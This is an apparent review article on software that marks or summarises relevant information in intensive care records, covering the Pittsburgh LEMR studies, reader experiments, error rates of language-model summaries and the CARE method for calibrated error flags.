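Whether a passage is relevant depends on who is reading it, for what task, and when. A low potassium result is relevant to a doctor who is about to prescribe furosemide, a drug that lowers potassium further. It matters much less to the radiologist reading the same patient's chest scan, or to the same doctor once a new result is normal. A developer's figures for how well a model finds "relevant" passages are therefore hard to interpret without knowing who chose the reference labels, for what task, and how much they already knew about the patient.

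### How the Pittsburgh system learned from physicians

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh built a prototype called the Learning Electronic Medical Record (LEMR). In *Using machine learning to selectively highlight patient information*, King, Cooper and colleagues (2019) specified the user as an ICU physician who knows the patient and is preparing at 8:00 to present the case on morning rounds. The system marks laboratory results, vital signs, ventilator settings and drugs. It displays notes in a separate column, but its models neither use nor mark them. King and colleagues name note text as a possible extension, so LEMR tests the marking method, but not on notes.

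Eleven ICU physicians reviewed the records of 178 past patients with acute kidney failure or acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the physician first read everything up to 8:00 on a random day of the stay, as if getting to know one of their own patients. The software then added the next 24 hours of data, and the physician prepared to present the case. Finally, a checkbox appeared beside every item, such as blood glucose or the insulin dose, and the physician ticked those pertinent to the presentation. The first step was well designed, because physicians who already know a patient look for different things from those who don't.

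King and colleagues trained a separate model for each item. The glucose model predicts whether a physician preparing to present the patient would tick glucose. It can use the patient's age, diagnosis, drugs and all other measurements, so it could in principle learn that physicians want to see glucose when a patient has just started insulin. For each laboratory test, the researchers calculated up to 35 numbers, including the latest value, the highest, the lowest and the slope between the last two values. After removing empty and duplicate columns, they had 6,935 numbers for each patient.

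The data set covered only 178 patients, and most of the 865 items a physician could have ticked were too rare to learn from. The researchers trained a model only if at least 20 patients had the item and physicians had ticked it for at least five of them, which left 80 items. They tried three standard algorithms on each. To test a model, they trained it on all the patients except one, checked its prediction for that one, and repeated this for every patient. Only 25 models reached the required precision of 0.67 and recall of 0.50, and these went into the final test.

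### What the system marked and what it missed

Twelve ICU physicians, five of whom had also supplied training labels, tested the system on 18 new patients with the same two conditions. Four of them ticked the relevant items for each patient without seeing any marks, and these ticks served as the reference labels. The software's marks had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.77. It marked about 15 of the roughly 109 items available per patient, and the physician had ticked about eight of those 15. Marks placed at random had a precision of 0.15.

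The recall of 0.77, the only recall figure in the paper's abstract, counts only the 25 kinds of item that had a model. When King and colleagues counted everything that the physicians had ticked, recall fell to 0.43. They treat the higher figure as an upper bound, which the system might reach if every item had a usable model. That may take a lot more data, since the 25 models were the best of 80 and the other 785 items had too few examples to train a model. The lower figure is the one that matters to a physician at the screen, because more than half of what the physicians wanted had no mark.

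Precision also fell, from at least 0.67 for each of the 25 models on the training patients to between 0.11 and 0.91 on the new patients. Some of this drop is to be expected after picking the best performers on a small data set, because some of them did well by luck.

Disagreement between physicians also limits precision. If two of the four physicians tick lactate for a patient and two do not, a mark on lactate is right for only half of them. No model that shows everyone the same marks can do better on that item. A precision of 0.52 is therefore less bad than it sounds, but about half of the orange boxes still surrounded something the reader had not asked for.

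### Marking in place or hiding the rest

The 12 physicians each reviewed all 18 patients, and the researchers varied which of three displays the physicians saw: the ordinary record, the same record with orange boxes around the marked items, or only the marked items. Each display was used in 72 reviews.

Physicians took an average of 140 seconds to prepare with the ordinary record, 146 seconds with marks in place and 115 seconds when the software hid the unmarked data. Marks in place saved no time. Hiding data saved 25 seconds, but if the displays made no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time (p = 0.09). King and colleagues counted the saving as significant because they had set their threshold at 0.10 instead of the more usual 0.05. Their analysis also treated the 216 reviews as unrelated, although the same 12 people did all of them, so the p-value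 is only approximate.

The time saved came at a price. After physicians had presented a case from the reduced display, the software revealed the rest of the record and let them revise what they had said. They then rated how much the revision would affect the patient's care:

| Result of seeing the hidden data | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 33 | 45.8% |
| Revision with no clinical impact | 6 | 8.3% |
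| Revision with minor impact | 20 | 27.8% |
| Revision with major impact | 13 | 18.1% |

At this rate, a trainee with nine patients would leave out something of major importance for one or two of them every morning. The table shows that the 18% is a share of reviews, although the paper's discussion section describes it as the share of hidden data items that had a major clinical impact. If that were right, the software would have hidden about 17 such items for each patient, since it hid about 94 items per patient in all.

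Even the correct figure needs careful interpretation, because physicians who used the ordinary record got no second look, and some of them might also have found something to add. The reduced display also hid every item without a model, however important, so the revisions reflect the small number of models as well as the models' mistakes.

King and colleagues introduced the reduced display only for the experiment and expect that clinicians will always have access to the full record. They would therefore deploy the version that marks data within the full record, but for that version they report only preparation time. They recorded what the physicians said in their presentations but did not have other clinicians grade it, so the study does not show whether the orange boxes made the presentations better or worse.

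### Eye tracking and differences between physicians

Ticking boxes takes physicians' time, and no ICU could ask its staff to do it during ordinary work. The Pittsburgh group therefore tried to get the labels from eye movements. While physicians prepared the training cases, a cheap eye tracker made for computer games recorded where they looked. If a physician looked at an item for at least 250 milliseconds, about as long as the eye rests on one spot in reading, the researchers counted it as an item the physician wanted.

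They trained 68 pairs of models, one of each pair on ticks and the other on eye movements, and tested both against physicians' ticks for new patients. Overall, they found no significant difference in AUROC. This is encouraging for eye tracking, but the evidence is weak because about 40% of the models in both groups had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. A poor model does no harm for some items. Physicians ticked creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in 59 of 68 reviews, so software could mark it every time without a model and usually be right. But for items that physicians want only some of the time, a model is useless if it can't predict when they want them.

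Looking at a value is also weaker evidence that a physician finds it important than ticking it. People have to look at a value to find out that it is unimportant, and a quarter of a second is enough to do so. Eye tracking would work even less well for notes, where readers pass over many sentences before reaching the one they need. The researchers found their device accurate enough to identify which part of the screen a physician was looking at, but not to follow every eye movement across a paragraph.

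The researchers later reanalysed the original 178 cases to examine how much the 11 physicians differed. Some ticked a much larger share of the items than others, even though most had similar experience in intensive care. The researchers built models that estimate both the physicians' shared habits and how each physician departs from them. If a physician has reviewed only a few cases, the model relies more on the shared habits. Across 73 items, this raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. The average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often physicians ticked the items fell from 0.16 to 0.07.

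Personal models are more accurate because they learn each reader's habits, including the bad ones. For example, a physician might rarely check phosphate, which can fall dangerously low when a starved patient starts to eat again. A personal model would learn to leave phosphate unmarked for that physician, who is the one most likely to overlook it. A model of the whole group would predict this physician's ticks less accurately but might well be more useful to them.

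### Did the clinicians look at the right things?

All of these models treat clinicians' choices as the correct answer. The group's design study, *Graphical Presentations of Clinical Data in a Learning Electronic Medical Record* (2020), acknowledges in the answer key to a short reader quiz that access patterns reveal a lot about the data physicians opened but nothing about the data they failed to open. If physicians as a group tend to overlook something, a model trained on their choices will overlook it too. The hospitalists whom Brown and colleagues tracked spent most of their time on "Impression and Plan", so software trained on their eye movements would mark the section they already read.

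LEMR's training rules make this worse, because an item got a model only if physicians had ticked it for at least five patients. An old penicillin allergy, a rare drug or an unusual test result would seldom reach that number, yet these are the facts a reader is most likely to miss. Few ICU physicians need a reminder to check creatinine in a patient with kidney failure, so a model can score well by marking what they would have found anyway.

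A model trained on what clinicians look for pools the attention of many people, so it can correct individual lapses, though not shared ones. If nine out of ten physicians check lactate in a certain kind of patient, a mark on lactate could help the tenth, who is tired or new to the unit. This argument is strongest for labels from experienced staff who had enough time, and weaker for eye movements recorded at six in the morning.

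The software's own marks could also bias labels collected on a working unit. King and colleagues expect that a mature system would learn automatically from how clinicians use the record. But marks attract the eye, so clinicians would look more at marked items, and training on those looks would reinforce the software's earlier choices. Developers could limit the problem by switching off the marks for a random sample of patients and training the software only on data from those patients.

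How clinicians approach a labelling task also matters. In *Capturing Requirements for a Data Annotation Tool for Intensive Care*, Wac, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) gave seven ICU doctors in Bristol printed hourly data from the same five admissions and asked them to mark when staff were weaning the patient off the ventilator. All seven used the same definition of weaning, but some started from the removal of the breathing tube and worked backwards, while others looked for the first sign of reduced support. They could also see the entire stay, including how it ended, which Wac and colleagues warn can bias labels. The Pittsburgh physicians saw the record only up to 8:00 on the morning of the rounds they were preparing for, so their labels are a better basis for software that has to work before anyone knows the outcome.

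Alternatively, a second clinician could review the full record afterwards and label the facts that the first reader should have noticed because they would have changed the plan. This is slow and brings in the reviewer's opinions and hindsight, but the labels would include facts the first reader missed, which ticks and eye movements cannot show. The 13 major revisions in the LEMR test are a small example, since each points to information that mattered and had no mark.

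*Graphical Presentations of Clinical Data in a Learning Electronic Medical Record* describes a design study in which five ICU physicians were observed and interviewed. Five physicians, including two from the first group, then took part in a focus group. They all liked the idea but worried that users would trust the marks too much and overlook essential data. They asked for unmarked data to stay within easy reach and for a way to report bad marks. They saw little use in colouring abnormal values, as Wright and colleagues also found, and preferred small flags for significant changes. These opinions about paper sketches came from eight physicians in one city. They are evidence of what physicians want, but not of how they would behave with the finished software.

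### Marking by vocabulary and by finding

Software can also choose what to mark by looking up a note's words in a medical vocabulary, without any record of what readers want. Dehkordi, Kollapally and colleagues (2024) tried this on MIMIC-III notes about heart patients in *Skimming of Electronic Health Records Highlighted by an Interface Terminology*. They first used SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms, but the software marked only about 35% of the words, mostly one at a time, and missed much of what they considered important.

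They therefore built a larger vocabulary for cardiology. In earlier work, they had collected note phrases that contained shorter SNOMED terms, accepting some and rejecting others. They trained a small neural network to tell the accepted phrases from the rejected ones. Next, they cut 500 notes into every possible run of up to nine words and added to the vocabulary the runs that the network classed as medical concepts. With some further SNOMED terms, the new vocabulary marked 63% of the words in notes kept aside for testing.

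Dehkordi and colleagues want clinicians to be able to skim a note by reading only the marked words, and they expect marking about 75% of the text to capture almost everything important. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of words marked, so a program that coloured the entire note would score 100%. The network's precision and recall were both 88%, but these figures measure how well it reproduced the researchers' decisions about what counts as a medical concept, not whether a clinician needs the marked phrases.

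Marking this much text limits precision in the usual sense. In the earlier example of a note with 40 sentences, 8 of them relevant, marks on 63% of the text would cover about 25 sentences. Even if these included all 8 relevant sentences, precision would be at most 0.32.

Unmarked text is also a problem, because short words can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The software marked "No" but missed "neg", and it missed "lost" in a sentence about a patient who felt he had lost weight. It also skipped numbers, many abbreviations and some verbs. The researchers point out that the difference between "reports" and "denies" can determine whether a patient is recorded as having a symptom, and they plan to add lists of verbs. Until then, anyone who read only the marked words would risk misunderstanding the note. The researchers have not tested the marks on readers.

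Software that extracts findings can label both "a drop in blood pressure" and "BP of 79/48" as hypotension, even though the two phrases share no words. But a critically ill patient has dozens of abnormal findings, and even if all of them are labelled accurately, a nurse still has to work out which ones matter at that moment.

Researchers often evaluate extracted findings by whether they help to predict an outcome. On MIMIC-III, they improve predictions of death. Whether the patient has pain is among the most informative findings, perhaps because patients who can report pain are awake, which the bedside nurse already knows. Vocabularies and extraction are probably most useful as a first step that identifies what each passage is about. A model like those in LEMR could then select the passages that a given reader needs.

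### Three more experiments with readers

LEMR tested marks on data, while several other experiments tested marks in note text or something similar. None of the others took place in an ICU.

Farri, Rahman and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of a Prototype Visualization Tool for New Information*, marked what was new in a note compared with earlier ones. This suits readers who already know the patient and must read through a lot of copied text. The tool used different colours for categories such as symptoms, laboratory results and the plan, and readers could switch each colour on or off. Eight interns (doctors in their first year after medical school) each worked on two of four patients with diabetes, one with the tool and one without. Each patient had eight or nine outpatient notes. The interns wrote an admission note, a summary or a referral, and said aloud what they were thinking.

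With a search tool, the reader decides what is relevant and the software only finds it. Park, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact on Clinical Task Efficiency*, compared ordinary search, which finds exact matches, with a language-aware version that also finds synonyms, abbreviations and misspellings. In the language-aware version, a search for "heart" also highlights "coronary" and "HF" (heart failure). Nineteen doctors and 16 medical students answered ten questions about each of three fictional patients, using no search for one patient, ordinary search for another and language-aware search for the third. The tool belonged to Canon Medical Research Europe, where three of the four named authors worked.

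Laker, Froehle and colleagues (2018), in *Quality and Efficiency of the Clinical Decision-Making Process*, tested the effect of drawing attention to a single fact. Twenty-four emergency physicians heard a recorded call from a helicopter crew about a man who had been in a car crash and became rigid after the crew put in a breathing tube. They then read a long medical record and wrote down the likely diagnoses and what they expected to happen next. For half of them, the call included one more sentence, saying the man had a history of allergies to anaesthesia. The record contained the same information for everyone, and that information pointed to malignant hyperthermia, a rare inherited condition in which certain anaesthetic drugs can kill.

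The main results, with those of LEMR for comparison, were:

| Experiment | Help for the reader | Time without → with help | Performance without → with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Marks in place | 140 → 146 seconds | Not reported |
| King and colleagues | Unmarked data hidden | 140 → 115 seconds | Not reported |
| Farri and colleagues | New text marked | 43 → 36 minutes (two interns together) | 6.8 → 2.3 facts not found (two interns together) |
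| Park and colleagues | Language-aware search | 20.2 → 17.9 minutes | 83.8% → 88.1% of marks for correct answers |
| Laker and colleagues | One fact emphasised | 266 → 421 seconds | Quality score 44.6 → 70.2 out of 100 |

### Time

Search saved time because readers no longer had to scroll through everything. Compared with no search, the language-aware version saved 2.3 minutes per patient and ordinary search saved 3.2 minutes. The difference between the two was not significant, so ordinary search was enough for speed alone. LEMR's reduced display also saved time by giving physicians less to read. Marking text in place does not shorten it, so a reader who wants to be sure of missing nothing still has to read it all.

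The eight interns in Farri and colleagues' experiment were about 16% faster with marks, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). The abstract swaps the two times, which makes the tool look slower, but the detailed results show that it was faster. Five interns took less time on the patient with marks and three took more. Interns were much quicker with marks when they wrote a summary or a referral, but no quicker overall when they wrote admission notes. Farri and colleagues suggest that an admission requires the whole history, so marking only what is new doesn't help much.

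The emergency physicians who had heard about the allergy took longer, though the researchers had predicted they would be faster. Timing began only after they had finished with the record, so the extra time went into thinking and writing. Laker and colleagues suggest that the sentence made physicians reason more carefully. Their reported p-value of 0.047 fits a one-sided test, which counts only differences in one direction. A two-sided test would put it above 0.05. Times also varied widely among the physicians who heard the sentence, so a few slow ones may account for much of the difference.

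### Accuracy

The emergency experiment had the largest effect on accuracy. An extra sentence drew physicians' attention to the right fact, and nine of the 12 who heard it recognised possible malignant hyperthermia, compared with four of the 12 who did not hear it. Four other physicians graded all the answers and gave much higher scores to the group that heard the sentence.

This result is best treated as a rough estimate of what a perfect mark could achieve, and software cannot be expected to match it. The researchers knew the answer and emphasised only the decisive fact, in the crew's call, where nobody could miss it. LEMR, by contrast, produced about 15 marks per patient, about half of them on things the reader had not wanted.

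Language-aware search raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points over both ordinary search and no search. Ordinary search was no more accurate than scrolling, presumably because it misses any fact that the note expresses in other words. The p-values were 0.02 against ordinary search and 0.08 against no search, and Park and colleagues had set their significance threshold at 0.10.

The researchers also lost many participants. Of 60 recruits, 44 finished and 35 entered the analysis, leaving groups of 7, 13 and 15. Everyone saw the three patients in the same order, and their group determined which kind of search they used for each patient. With unequal groups, a tool can look good because more people used it on the easy patient. They weighted the results to correct for this, but a group of seven provides little data for such a correction.

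The questions also told readers what to look for, such as whether the patient had a history of stroke. Search works well for such questions. But a doctor who has no reason to suspect a penicillin allergy might never search for one, and a search tool cannot help then, however good its list of synonyms.

Marks on new text looked promising in the small experiment with interns. Across all the patients, the number of facts the interns missed fell from 27 to 9, and the number of wrong conclusions fell from 9 to 5. But the p-values were 0.08 and 0.09, and neither met the stricter threshold of 0.01 that Farri and colleagues had set because they were running five tests.

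A more serious problem is that they counted a fact as missing only when an intern, thinking aloud, indicated that they couldn't find it. An intern who read only the coloured text and never realised that something was missing would have said nothing, and so would have appeared to miss nothing. The measure therefore leaves out the kind of error that marks are most likely to cause. One intern described this risk afterwards: "It could mislead you because it's saying that's the only change". Of the interns' comments on how the marks affected their attention, five were positive and four were negative.

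### Mental effort

Software could make reading less tiring even if it saved no time. Researchers usually measure this with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate their effort, frustration and time pressure. Pollack and Pratt used it in *Association of Health Record Visualizations With Physicians' Cognitive Load* (2020) with 29 physicians at a children's hospital in Seattle, who had to decide which of five fictional patients to see first. Each physician tried three displays. One showed how much staff had done for each patient hour by hour, another grouped the data by medical problem, and the third plotted patients by how much they had changed and how abnormal their results were.

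The display of change required the least effort. For finding information about one patient, its median effort score was 30.3 out of 100, compared with 36.6 for the display of problems and 48.5 for the hourly display. Only the difference between the change and hourly displays was statistically significant. For comparing patients, the scores were 29.1, 43.5 and 39.9, and only the difference between the change and problem displays was significant. Three-quarters of the physicians liked the display of change best, which agrees with ICU clinicians' stated wish to see what is new. But Pollack and Pratt did not compare the displays with an ordinary record, so we can't tell from their results how much effort any of them would save in practice.

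The study also did not measure whether physicians ranked the patients correctly. It asked them for one ranking after a first glance and another after a full review. With the hourly display, 62% of physicians gave the same ranking both times, compared with 41% for the display of change and 31% for the display of problems. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance, and a physician could give the same wrong ranking twice. Still, the hourly display, which had the most consistent rankings, was not the one physicians found easiest.

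Participants in Park and colleagues' experiment entered almost twice as many search terms with ordinary search as with language-aware search, probably because they had to try several synonyms. In a survey afterwards, 93% agreed that language-aware search would make their work more efficient than ordinary search, although it had not made them faster. Hospitals that choose software by asking staff whether it saves time may therefore be misled.

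Lower effort and better performance can go together. *Association of the Usability of Electronic Health Records With Cognitive Workload* (2019) compared physicians using an ordinary record with physicians using an improved one. Those using the improved record had a significantly lower mental workload, and those whose version made it easier to track results over time managed more of the abnormal results properly. The improved record changed how test results were laid out and tracked, but did not add marks to notes.

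## Marks made by language models: sources, missing facts and unsupported claims

The LEMR models learned from physicians' ticks, and each could mark only the item King and colleagues had trained it on. A large language model, which learns to produce text from enormous collections of writing, can instead follow an instruction such as "find what the night doctor needs to know about this patient". It can copy out passages for the software to mark in the notes. It can also write a summary with links to the notes, or check an existing summary against the notes and mark errors and omissions.

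### Copying passages and writing new text

When a model copies a passage, ordinary software can search the notes for exactly the same words. If the model altered or invented the passage, the search fails and the software can discard it. The remaining marks are therefore all on words that appear in the record.

Those words can still mislead. The outdated plan to stop dobutamine that Grattan and colleagues found in a Portland note would pass this check. "Melena" cut out of "wo melena" would also pass, as would a suspected diagnosis without the later sentence that rules it out. A mark inside the note at least keeps the surrounding text in view, unlike a list of quotations on a separate screen.

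A model that writes new text can combine sources. "Kidney function has worsened every day since Monday" might sum up four notes, none of which contains that sentence. But the model can also make claims that the sources don't support. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* gives examples from 31 summaries of calls about patients with heart attacks. Several times, the referring doctor said that a drug was being considered or was ready to give, and the summary reported it as given. In another case, the model combined a confused mental state with a history of cirrhosis and wrote "hepatic encephalopathy", a brain disorder caused by liver disease. The diagnosis may well have been right, but nobody on the call had mentioned it, and a reader would assume the referring doctor had.

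Language models are not yet much better than simpler methods at choosing what to include in a summary. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to estimate how likely a physician would be to include each sentence of a patient's notes in the summary of the hospital stay. On 750 internal medicine admissions, its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a standard method based on word frequencies. GPT-5-mini also produced the reference labels, by comparing each sentence with the clinician's summary. These labels agreed only moderately with labels from two clinicians, so both AUROC figures are approximate.

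### Links from a summary to its sources

Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, summarized the records of patients admitted with heart failure. They first listed what a doctor needs to know, such as past heart procedures and weight without excess fluid. A language model extracted these items from earlier notes, and the software grouped them by topic and date. The model then turned them into a readable summary, and the software listed the type, date and identifier of each source note at the bottom. Landes, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization*, also aimed to trace a summary's content to its source. They combined language models with graphs that represent the meaning of sentences, and tested the method on MIMIC-III.

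Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, using the ordinary record for some patients and the record plus a summary for others. With the summary, they took an average of 9.5 minutes per patient instead of 10.3, and answered 86.7% of the questions correctly instead of 88.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The physicians who used the summary most were faster, but they may have used it more when it contained the answers. Seven of the eight still said the summaries would save them time, much like the participants in Park and colleagues' search experiment.

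The physicians valued the references but disliked having to scroll down to find them. When they had a summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone, without checking the record. A link makes checking easier, but someone still has to open it and see whether the passage supports the claim. Links don't help with facts the summary left out, because there is no sentence to link from.

### How often summaries go wrong

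Published error rates differ widely, partly because some studies count errors by sentence and others count summaries with at least one error. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reported sentence-level rates of 1.47% for unsupported claims and 3.45% for missing facts across 450 notes. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) found unsupported claims in 42% of GPT-4's summaries and missing facts in 47%. If each sentence had a 1.47% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, about 40% of 35-sentence summaries would contain at least one unsupported claim, which is close to the 42% found for GPT-4.

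The rates also depend on how thoroughly people check. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, analysed comments that ten physicians at UC San Diego wrote about 147 summaries. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and unsupported or wrong information five times. One summary left out that doctors were evaluating the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the summarised notes. Another described the narrowing of a heart valve as moderate, when it was recorded as severe in a note. Physicians can report a missing fact only if they already know it or find it in the notes, so the true number of omissions was probably higher.

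Three studies come closer to intensive care. Urquhart, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, used real notes from an ICU in Galway, Ireland. Clinicians listed the important events of six stays, and other clinicians scored how many of them each summary reported. GPT-4 scored 41.5%, ChatGPT 19.2% and Llama 2, a model from Meta, 16.5%. These scores overstate typical performance, because the researchers ran each model three times and clinicians picked the best summary. However, the notes for a stay ran to between 15,000 and 61,000 words, and GPT-4 could process only about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. The software had to split the notes and recombine the results, which may explain some of the missed events. GPT-4 also made four unsupported claims, including that staff would stop two drugs that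 support blood pressure after the patient left the ICU. The researchers considered all four minor.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance in Generating Clinically Relevant Intensive Care Unit Discharge Summaries*, Mudumbai, Chung and colleagues (2025) used BART to write summaries from 20 physician notes for each of ten MIMIC-III patients. Four ICU specialists gave the summaries a median of 4 out of 5 for fluency but only 2 for overall quality relative to summaries written by people. The summaries often left out details specific to the patient. BART is much older and weaker than GPT-4, so these results provide little evidence about current software.

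Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, tested more recent models, but on transcripts of five simulated ICU rounds instead of written notes. They divided each case into clinical facts and checked which ones appeared in the progress note the model wrote. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, left out fewer than half as many facts as its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also added more unsupported content, though with five cases that increase could be due to chance.

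The Stanford figures in the table come from a ten-week hospital pilot that TechTarget reported on. Physicians rated 100 summaries and found inaccuracies in 20% of them. They counted unsupported claims separately.

| Study | Material | Model | Missing facts | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 100 emergency visits | GPT-4 | In 47% of summaries | In 42% of summaries |
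| Kahl and colleagues | 147 chart summaries | GPT-4 | 46 comments | 5 comments |
| TechTarget (Stanford pilot) | 100 hospital-stay summaries | Gemini 2.5 Pro | In 25% of summaries | In 2% of summaries |
| Urquhart and colleagues | 6 ICU stays | GPT-4 | 58.5% of key events | 4 in total |
| Verma and colleagues | 5 simulated ICU rounds | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% of facts | 1.3% |
| Verma and colleagues | 5 simulated ICU rounds | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.3% of facts | 3.9% |

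In every row, missing facts outnumber unsupported claims. There appears to be no published error rate for a current model on real ICU notes, but the improvement between the two Claude models suggests that one would do much better than GPT-4 did in Galway.

### Chart summaries in hospital record systems

Hospitals already use such summaries on a large scale. Epic, a major US supplier of record systems, said in January 2026 that clinicians use its patient summaries more than 16 million times a month, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026). Epic's *AI for Clinicians* also advertises Inpatient Insights, which highlights recent changes in a patient's data and summarises the patient's condition. AMIA's *From Flood to Focus* (2026) describes how Inova, a US health system, introduced Inpatient Insights.

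Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero*, an assistant inside Epic's record system, answers questions about a patient and links its answers to the underlying data. Penn was still testing it in January 2026. The summaries in the Stanford pilot also cited their sources. Doctors could ignore the summaries, and Stanford University (2026) reports that the demand surprised the researchers. Doctors used the summaries in 57% of the final discharge documents and rated about 88% of the unedited summaries as having no potential for harm.

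Direct comparisons with physicians are less favourable. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing whether software or a physician had written each one. The software's summaries were shorter and about as correct, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of them, compared with 95.5% of the physicians' summaries. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, residents at NYU Langone in New York edited drafts from a tool inside Epic less than drafts by physicians, although senior physicians found more errors in the tool's drafts.

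None of these evaluations took place in an ICU, where the volume of text could be a serious problem. The version of Epic's tool that Kahl and colleagues tested accepted about 8,000 tokens, and 27 comments were complaints about such limits. A trial registration on the website Syfrah lists the limit of an Epic summary tool as 24,000 characters or 30 notes. Two resident notes of the median length in the Portland ICU would nearly reach that character limit. Newer models can accept far more text, but a hospital should find out how much of the record its product sends to the model. Another trial registered on Syfrah will test an assistant in intensive care that prepares an overview of the stay for rounds.

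### Checking a summary against the notes

Software can look for unsupported claims by checking a summary one statement at a time. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) splits a text into single facts and checks each one against the patient's record. Missing facts are harder to find, because the software has to search all the notes, identify what is important and check whether the summary covers it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) argues that language models are better at confirming what a note contains than at detecting what it lacks.

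*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a method that flags possible errors in a summary without changing it. Red flags mark summary sentences that may be unsupported, and blue flags mark important source sentences that the summary may have left out. CARE sets its cutoffs for flagging sentences using examples with known errors, so that the expected rate of missed errors stays below a limit the hospital chooses. Most detectors instead flag sentences that score beyond a conventional cutoff, without an estimate of how many errors this will miss.

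For each of those examples, called calibration documents, GPT-5 labels which summary sentences the source supports, which source sentences are important and which of those the summary covers. An important source sentence that the summary does not cover counts as a missing fact. GPT-5 can use a human-written summary to judge which sentences are important.

GPT-5-mini, which is cheaper, then scores the same sentences without access to the human summary, as it must in daily use. It rates each summary sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and CARE takes the average. Three ratings of "supported" and two of "partly supported" give a score of 0.8. Source sentences get scores for importance and coverage in the same way.

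### Calibrating the flags for unsupported claims

CARE flags every summary sentence whose support score is at or below a threshold λ. A higher λ flags more sentences and misses fewer errors. For each possible λ, the software counts the calibration documents that contain at least one unsupported claim without a flag. Call this number k(λ), the number of calibration documents n and the risk limit α. CARE chooses the smallest λ for which

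$$\frac{k(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

With 99 calibration documents and a limit of 15%, k + 1 must be at most 15, so at most 14 documents may contain an unflagged unsupported claim. Suppose the counts are as follows:

| Threshold λ | Documents with an unflagged unsupported claim | (k + 1)/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 21 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.10 |

CARE would choose 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 would also meet the limit, but it would give the reader more flags to check.

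The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next patient's document, whose errors nobody knows yet. The calculation counts it as a failure, which is the worst case. If the errors in all 100 documents were known, one could choose the lowest threshold that leaves at most 15 failures. If the new document comes from the same population as the other 99, it is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its chance of being a failure at that threshold is at most 15%. CARE's threshold can't be lower than this one, because CARE counts the new document as a failure, so its flags catch at least as much. This method, called conformal risk control, works however good or bad the scores are.

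Poor scores still make the flags less useful. When Bedi and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers, CARE met the limit by flagging every sentence of every summary.

### Calibrating the search for missing facts

A source sentence gets a blue flag only if its importance score is at least τ and its score for being absent from the summary is at least γ. CARE has to choose the two thresholds together, because applying an arbitrary γ after choosing τ would exclude some of the missing facts that passed the first test. When Bedi and colleagues set the thresholds separately in this way, the average share of missing facts without a flag rose to between 19% and 50%, depending on the data.

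The loss for each document is also different here:

$$L(\tau,\gamma)=\frac{\text{missing facts without a flag}}{\text{all missing facts}}$$

If a summary left out 20 important sentences and CARE flags 19 of them, the loss is 1/20, or 5%. If the summary left out nothing important, the loss is 0. The aim is to keep the average loss, R, at or below 15%.

CARE tests up to 441 pairs of thresholds, in an order fixed in advance from those that flag the most text towards those that flag the least. For each pair, it uses the calibration documents to test whether R is within the limit. It accepts the pair if results that good would occur at most 5% of the time when R was above the limit, and it stops at the first pair that fails. It then uses the accepted pair with the fewest flags per document. If no pair passes, it flags the whole source text.

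Stopping at the first failure matters because, among 441 separate tests, some bad pairs would pass by luck. With a fixed order, CARE can accept a bad pair only by accepting the first bad pair it reaches, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The result is the guarantee

$$\Pr\bigl(R(\tau,\gamma)\le 0.15\bigr)\ge 0.95$$

The method needs at least 19 calibration documents because its test result must fall below 0.05. Even if CARE missed nothing, the lowest possible result with n documents is 0.85^n, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 19. With 50 to 100 documents, the number of flags is close to what a much larger set would give.

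### What the guarantee does not cover

Both limits are averages over many patients. On a unit with 20 patients, a 15% risk means that up to three summaries on average could contain an unflagged unsupported claim, and staff can't tell from the software which ones. CARE can meet its guarantee for missing facts while overlooking some in nearly every document, as long as the average share overlooked stays low. In Bedi and colleagues' tests on MIMIC, it overlooked at least one missing fact in 63% of documents, and a third or more of them in the worst 5%. Every fact also counts equally, whether it is an allergy or a minor past illness.

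The guarantee does not apply to subgroups. CARE could do worse on patients with long, complicated stays and better on those with short ones, and the overall average would hide the difference. The guarantee also does not hold when the data change. A new note template, a different hospital or an updated summary model can change the errors in summaries, so staff would need to recalibrate the system. Bedi and colleagues calibrated the flags for unsupported claims on the shorter documents in one set of hospital records and tested them on the longer ones. In the test, 17.5% of documents contained an unsupported claim that was not flagged, above the 15% limit.

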